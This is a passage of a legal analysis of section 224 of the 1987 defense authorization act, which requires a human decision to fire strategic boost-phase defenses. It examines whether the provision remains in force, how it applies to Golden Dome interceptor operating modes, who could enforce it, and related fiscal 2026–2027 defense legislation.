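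People had been arguing about automation in SDI for several years. By a widely repeated account, Senator Paul Tsongas asked at a 1984 hearing whether anyone had told Reagan that he would be out of the decision, and the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, said he himself hadn't. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could ever trust the battle management software, which would have to work the first time in a real war. Supporters thought testing could solve this. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed feeding the computers simulated attacks, which they couldn't tell from real ones, so that commanders could see how they would behave in war.

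SDI's planners had already promised to keep people in control. Their 1987 design put the layers of defense under human command from centers in the United States, so section 224 may have done little more than turn that promise into law. No committee report or floor speech explaining the section seems to be well known, so readers have to infer its purpose from its wording, the sections around it and the wider debate.

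### Whether the law is still in force

Section 224 has no expiration date, although Congress set time limits on several neighboring provisions. The limit on testing applied to funds for fiscal 1988 and earlier years, the annual reports on SDI were due only in 1988 and 1989, and funding for a new SDI research center was to stop after five years.

The main reason for doubt is how the U.S. Code presents the section. As of August 2025, the Code lists it in the notes under section 4205 of title 10, which is about schedules for buying weapons. The note summarizes the law instead of reproducing it, and uses the past tense ("prohibited"), which makes the ban look expired. But the entry doesn't end with a notice that Congress repealed the provision, as many nearby entries do.

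An office of the House of Representatives compiles the Code, and its editors often shorten provisions they consider finished or obsolete. Their edits can't repeal a provision. The legally authoritative text is in the Statutes at Large, the official collection of acts as Congress passed them, and it remains law until it expires or Congress repeals it. A law printed in a note has the same force as one printed in a numbered section.

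The summary isn't evidence that the law is still in force, either, because many of the provisions it lists are orders that were carried out long ago, such as a 1997 instruction to prepare for a missile defense test in fiscal 1999. A ban, unlike those orders, requires continuing compliance. The summary also omits the words "plan for", so an official who read only the Code could miss part of what the law forbids.

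Congress has treated provisions in these notes as still in force. In 1993 it amended section 223, the ban on giving SDI technology to the Soviet Union, to cover Russia and the other successor states. It seems to have repealed section 226, the ban on deployment, in a 1996 cleanup of missile defense laws that did not change section 224. The Section 809 Panel, which Congress created to simplify defense acquisition law, reviewed the notes in 2018 and recommended the potential repeal of 100 of them. Repeal would be unnecessary if provisions in the notes lapsed on their own.

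In December 2024, Congress cleaned up the missile defense notes again. It moved at least eight provisions, including the 2014 testing law, into new numbered sections and repealed at least three others without replacing them. It neither moved nor repealed Section 224, which was in the same set of notes. Lawmakers may have wanted to keep the ban as it was, but it's at least as likely that their staff skipped an entry that looked obsolete. Even if they did, the ban would remain law.

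The defense act for fiscal 2026 doesn't seem to have repealed it. GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the official record of the bill, lists the earlier laws that the bill refers to. The list includes dozens of public laws but not Public Law 100-180, and no page from the volume of the Statutes at Large that contains section 224. A repeal would normally cite one or the other. An automated list of the act's repeals, in LegisLetter's *S. 1071* (2025), doesn't include the section, though such a list can miss things. (The 2026 act has its own section 224, which creates an institute for defense AI and has nothing to do with the 1987 law.)

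The bill refers to section 4205 of title 10, but even deleting that section wouldn't repeal the separate laws in its notes. Acquisition reform could also have led to repeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform*, two reform bills, the SPEED and FoRGED Acts, raised the issue of how many statutes to repeal, and committees put many of the bills' provisions into drafts of the 2026 act. Any provisions that survived would be in the final act, so the missing citation is also evidence that they didn't repeal the 1987 law.

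Courts rarely find that Congress repealed a law by implication, so an argument that it repealed section 224 when it ordered new missile defenses would probably fail. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court held that when two statutes can coexist, courts should give effect to both unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. An order to build a boost-phase defense can coexist with section 224's requirement that a person decide when it fires.

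Section 224 is therefore probably still law. However, the evidence about the 2026 act is indirect, and a repeal could be a single line, so any program relying on whether Section 224 is still in force should have its lawyers check the act's full text.

### What the ban covers

The law mentions SDI only in its heading, "SDI architecture to require human decision making", while several neighboring sections name the program in their text. A lawyer for Golden Dome might first argue from that heading that the law applied only to SDI, which ended in 1993. But courts use headings to interpret unclear wording, not to narrow clear wording, and defending the United States against intercontinental missiles is strategic defense whatever the program is called.

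The word "strategic" excludes some uses. The 1987 act refers separately to defenses against "tactical" ballistic missiles, which have shorter ranges and threaten forces abroad. There is a good argument that section 224 doesn't apply to a constellation meant only to protect aircraft carriers in the Pacific.

The ban applies to every federal agency, so it clearly covers Guetlein's office, though it is uncertain whether that office is on the Directive's list of organizations that submit weapons for review. The ban doesn't bind companies directly, so a contractor could write automatic fire control software with its own money, but the Space Force couldn't pay a prize for it or help develop it further.

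Because the law covers planning and funding, it applies much earlier than senior review. A company can build and fly a prototype before the Directive requires any approval, but the government may not fund even a prototype of a command system that section 224 forbids. A study comparing different levels of automation probably isn't a plan to develop one of them, but Guetlein's wish for adjustable automation is closer to a plan. The top setting might exclude boost-phase shots, but if it would fire at boosting missiles by itself, working toward it already seems to violate the law.

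Because Congress focused on command and control, Section 224 applies directly to the ground software that chooses an interceptor's targets. This also avoids a problem in the Directive, under which officials might classify the interceptor separately from that software. Section 224 should also cover a satellite that makes its own decisions, as a Brilliant Pebbles satellite could have done, because a computer that decides when to fire performs command and control wherever it is. This case is slightly less clear, since someone could call the onboard computer part of the weapon and not a command system, but that reading would exempt the most independent weapon from a law on human decisions.

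Section 224 applies to what a system "would permit", so a promise not to use an automatic setting isn't enough if the setting exists. Under the Directive, by contrast, an autonomous capability that the department doesn't intend to use probably doesn't trigger a review. Taken to an extreme, section 224 would ban all fire control software, because a programmer can always change it. It is more sensible to apply the test to what the system can do as built, without new code. An interceptor would then fail if only its operating manual ruled out the automatic mode, and pass if its software won't fire without an operator's command.

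The ban covers only the boost and post-boost phases. Congress didn't explain this limit in the text. It may have thought that the temptation to automate was greatest when time was shortest, or that crews would have time to decide later in the missile's flight. Section 224 therefore doesn't prevent the Pentagon from developing an automatic midcourse defense, which would intercept warheads as they coast through space.

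The line between boost phase and midcourse would be hard to apply to Golden Dome, because program officials want interceptors that can attack a missile in several phases. An interceptor might fire while the missile's motors are burning but reach it after the warheads have separated. The law's wording could be read to cover this case, because firing begins in the boost phase, or to exclude it, because the collision comes in midcourse. The first reading is safer, since Congress was regulating the decision to fire. Software that serves both phases would need a lock that allows automatic fire in midcourse and prevents it earlier.

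### How the law applies to the four operating modes

| Operating mode | Under section 224 | Senior review under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Individual selection | Allowed | Not needed |
| Salvo approval | Probably allowed | Needed if the salvo isn't a specific target group, unless an exemption applies |
| Veto | Barred | Needed, unless an exemption applies |
| Advance authorization | Probably barred if nobody decides after the launch | Needed, unless an exemption applies |

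An operator who picks a missile and orders an attack on it has made an affirmative decision. Software may do the rest, including choosing the interceptor and timing the shot, because the law governs how firing starts. A kill vehicle may also home in on the missile by itself.

Salvo approval probably satisfies the law too. Section 224 is more lenient than the Directive here because it has no equivalent of the Directive's "specific target group." A general who sees 12 missiles rising and orders an attack on everything launched from the same field in the next ten minutes has clearly decided to open fire. Under the Directive, that order might make the weapon autonomous because the order covers missiles that haven't been launched yet.

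Veto mode doesn't satisfy the 1987 law, which requires an affirmative human decision to fire. If the interceptor fires when a countdown ends because nobody objected, nobody has made that decision. The Directive treats veto mode more favorably, since a working veto can make a weapon operator-supervised and help it qualify for an exemption from senior review. A program that designed its interceptor around a veto to avoid that review could therefore end up with a weapon that Congress had forbidden.

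Advance authorization is the hardest of the four to judge. The law doesn't specify when the decision must come or require one for each missile, and a commander who enables the constellation has taken an affirmative step. Congress also wrote of letting "strategic defenses" open fire, which could mean a whole defense starting to fight rather than one interceptor attacking one missile. A supporter of advance authorization could add that Congress knew how short the boost phase was and presumably didn't mean to make boost-phase defense impossible.

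The main objection to the permissive reading is that firing must begin "by" a human decision. If a commander enables the system on Monday and it attacks a rocket on Thursday, the software started the attack, and the commander only made it possible. Under the permissive reading, the law would also ban almost nothing, because somebody has to switch on every weapon. It would still prohibit a constellation permanently armed from the day it reached orbit, but it would allow an order that stayed in force for years, which would have much the same effect.

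The law is better read as requiring a person to decide to fire after learning of a launch or an attack. Boost-phase defense would still be possible, since the constellation can include enough interceptors to leave a person 25 or 30 seconds to decide. But an order that an officer gives during an attack, covering the launches that follow, would be much easier to defend as legal than one signed the week before. Pentagon lawyers could still make a respectable argument for advance authorization, and quite possibly nobody outside the department would be able to challenge it.

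The Pentagon developed the Kinetic Energy Interceptor while section 224 was in force. Its battery commander would have received "Weapons Free" permission before an attack, which raises the question of whether advance permission satisfies the law. The system may also have required a crew member to press a button before each shot. If it did not, the program's lawyers either thought advance permission was enough or never considered the law. Either way, the program is a weak precedent because the Pentagon canceled it before deployment.

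One design could give the operator more time without relying on advance authorization. The interceptor would launch automatically on a course that misses the missile, and its kill vehicle would correct that course only after a person ordered it to attack. The operator might have about as long to decide as with an abort link, which instead requires an order to stop the attack.

It is unclear whether this design would be legal. The ban covers a system that can "initiate the directing" of fire, and launching an interceptor toward a missile could count as the first step. But an interceptor that will miss unless someone intervenes isn't yet directing *damaging* fire. The larger drawback is that an enemy could defeat the defense by jamming the link. Engineers could let the interceptor attack by default when it loses contact, but then it would fire without an affirmative decision, which the law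 forbids.

### Who may make the decision

The president doesn't have to make the decision personally. Another part of the 1987 act uses the term "National Command Authority", meaning the president and the Secretary of Defense, so Congress could have required a decision at that level. It instead required a decision at "an appropriate level of authority". The law therefore allows authority to be delegated in advance if the officer who receives it then decides whether to fire.

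That choice suits Golden Dome's current mission, because a law requiring the president's approval would fail in a decapitation strike, the threat Guetlein now prioritizes. The 1987 act also ordered a report on using SDI technology against a similar threat, a limited Soviet attack "aimed at disrupting the National Command Authority".

Congress didn't define "appropriate", a word the Directive also uses in its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Section 224 is about the rank or responsibility of the person deciding, while the Directive is about how much judgment people exercise. A four-star general who approves every alert within two seconds might satisfy the law but not the Directive. The reverse could be true of a well-trained lieutenant who studies each launch carefully but has no authority to fire.

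### Who could enforce it

Nobody has the specific job of enforcing section 224. It sets no penalty and requires no reports or official certification that a system complies. No agency or court seems to have publicly applied it to a program in the 39 years since it passed, but few programs could have tested it because the United States has never put a boost-phase defense into regular service.

A lawsuit is unlikely to succeed. An advocacy group or a concerned citizen would have trouble showing the personal harm that federal courts require. A company that lost a contract to a competitor with automatic fire control might have a better claim, but suing could hurt its chances of winning future contracts. Courts are also reluctant to overrule the military's decisions about weapons.

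The first real check is the Pentagon's own legal review of the weapon, which should address section 224. But the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, and their opinions are usually not public. They might also overlook section 224, because the U.S. Code describes it in the past tense.

Congress has stronger tools. A committee could ask Guetlein at a hearing whether the program complies, or ask GAO for a legal opinion. GAO holds that an agency violates the Antideficiency Act, the main law against unauthorized spending, when it spends money on something a statute forbids. The executive branch has taken a narrower view of bans outside appropriations acts, so it might dispute GAO's opinion. Congress could avoid that dispute by repeating the ban in the bill that funds Golden Dome.

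Section 224 controls what agencies may develop and pay for, which is at the center of Congress's powers. The Pentagon might still object that Congress can't tell the commander in chief how to fight, but that objection would be fairly strong only against a law that dictated orders during a battle. Section 224 has no exception for urgent military need, so a president who wanted an automatic boost-phase defense would have to persuade Congress to change the law or rely on a generous interpretation of it.

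Section 224 therefore covers far fewer weapons than the Directive but is harder for officials to avoid legally. It has no exemption for local defense, no waiver and no option of approval by three senior officials, and rewriting the Directive wouldn't affect it. However, the Directive has a working procedure, with named reviewers and questions they have to answer, while compliance with section 224 depends almost entirely on someone remembering the law.

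### Later missile defense laws

In 2017 Congress ordered the Missile Defense Agency to develop a space-based intercept layer if funds were available. The layer was to be regionally focused, provide boost-phase defense and become operational "at the earliest practicable date". Congress also called for a test bed for the weapon's fire control, which would use simulations, real data, hardware and algorithms to measure performance from detecting a target to intercepting it.

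In that order, Congress didn't address who would decide to fire. That doesn't authorize automatic firing, because the agency could build everything on the list and still require an operator's decision. But Congress also didn't ask for tests of whether people could decide in time, though the test bed would have been an obvious place to run them.

The defense act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, gave Golden Dome a basis in law. When negotiators released the final bill, Payload reported that a future president would need an act of Congress to end the program. The current policy, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §5501*, calls for "deploying and maintaining a next-generation missile defense shield". It covers ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and other advanced aerial threats, and aims to guarantee that the United States could respond with nuclear weapons,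 but it doesn't mention human decisions.

The act also requires the Pentagon to plan how it will achieve the goals of Trump's January 2025 executive order, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities*. Those goals include boost-phase interceptors in orbit. This provision comes closer than any other in these laws to endorsing the weapon, but it too is compatible with section 224, because the Pentagon can plan for the interceptors as long as it doesn't plan for them to open fire on their own.

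Another provision, listed by Goss in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*, bans privatized or subscription-based interception. The ban should prevent the government from buying missile defense as a service from a company that owns the interceptors. But a government-owned constellation could still be fully automatic under the ban.

According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025), the same act withholds travel money and other funds until the Pentagon delivers an overdue study of space-based missile defense by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the government. Congress could use the same pressure to get a written explanation of how the interceptors comply with section 224. The explanation would fit in the annual Golden Dome report that the act requires. Payload's list of that report's contents includes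 threats, costs, schedules and the next year's tests, but not control over firing.

A separate proposal, the GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025, would set out the program in more detail. Its full name is the Ground and Orbital Launched Defeat of Emergent Nuclear Destruction and Other Missile Engagements Act (Bill Sponsor, *GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill's definition of an unmanned system, which Congress.wiki reproduces, uses the word "autonomous" and covers machines on land, at sea, in the air or in space that can attack singly or in swarms. The definition seems to describe the threats that Golden Dome should stop, so it wouldn't by itself limit how American interceptors choose their targets.

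### What the Pentagon must tell Congress about the Directive

Under two recent laws, Congress receives information about the Directive but doesn't vote on it. Section 251 of the defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the Directive. Because the notice comes after the change, a rule exempting homeland missile defense from senior review could already be in effect when the committees learn of it. If the Pentagon met the White House's deadline of early September 2026 for a revision, the committees should have been notified by early October. They don't have to make the notice public.

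Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports to congressional committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The reports must cover weapons that senior officials have approved and those that received a waiver. The committees should therefore learn of it if the Deputy Secretary waives review for an orbiting interceptor, even if the public doesn't.

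These reports could easily omit the interceptors, however, because a weapon that a program office classifies as exempt needs neither an approval nor a waiver and so may never appear in either category. That is a serious gap, since lawmakers might want to question a doubtful claim of "local defense." An official could also argue that an interceptor isn't a *lethal* weapon, since it is meant to destroy a missile with nobody on board. Section 224 avoids that argument by covering "damaging or lethal" fire.

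The reports also end too early. Golden Dome's second stage runs to 2035, so the decision to field the interceptors could come years after the last report. Congress could fix both problems by extending the reporting requirement and making it cover every weapon for which a program has claimed an exemption.

### The 2026 defense bills

The House had a chance to address control of the interceptors directly in H.R. 8800, its defense bill for fiscal 2027, which was introduced on May 13, 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The part of the bill written by the subcommittee responsible for missile defense has only one section on missile defense (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). That section would give the Secretary 180 days to produce an alternative plan for buying the munitions that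 Golden Dome needs. The plan would have to cover quantities for 2028, factory capacity and possible substitutes, but not who decides to fire the munitions.

Other committees or later amendments could still add a rule on human control. The Senate committee's draft would strengthen the testing of autonomous weapons in general. Stronger testing could produce better evidence about an interceptor's mistakes, but it wouldn't require a person to decide when the interceptor fires.

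Congress was still considering the fiscal 2027 act in early December 2026, so lawmakers could still clarify or repeal section 224. A useful amendment would state whether the human decision must come after a launch, and whether the law covers an interceptor that fires during the boost phase but hits its target later. It could also move the section from the notes to the main text of title 10, where a program manager would be much more likely to find it.
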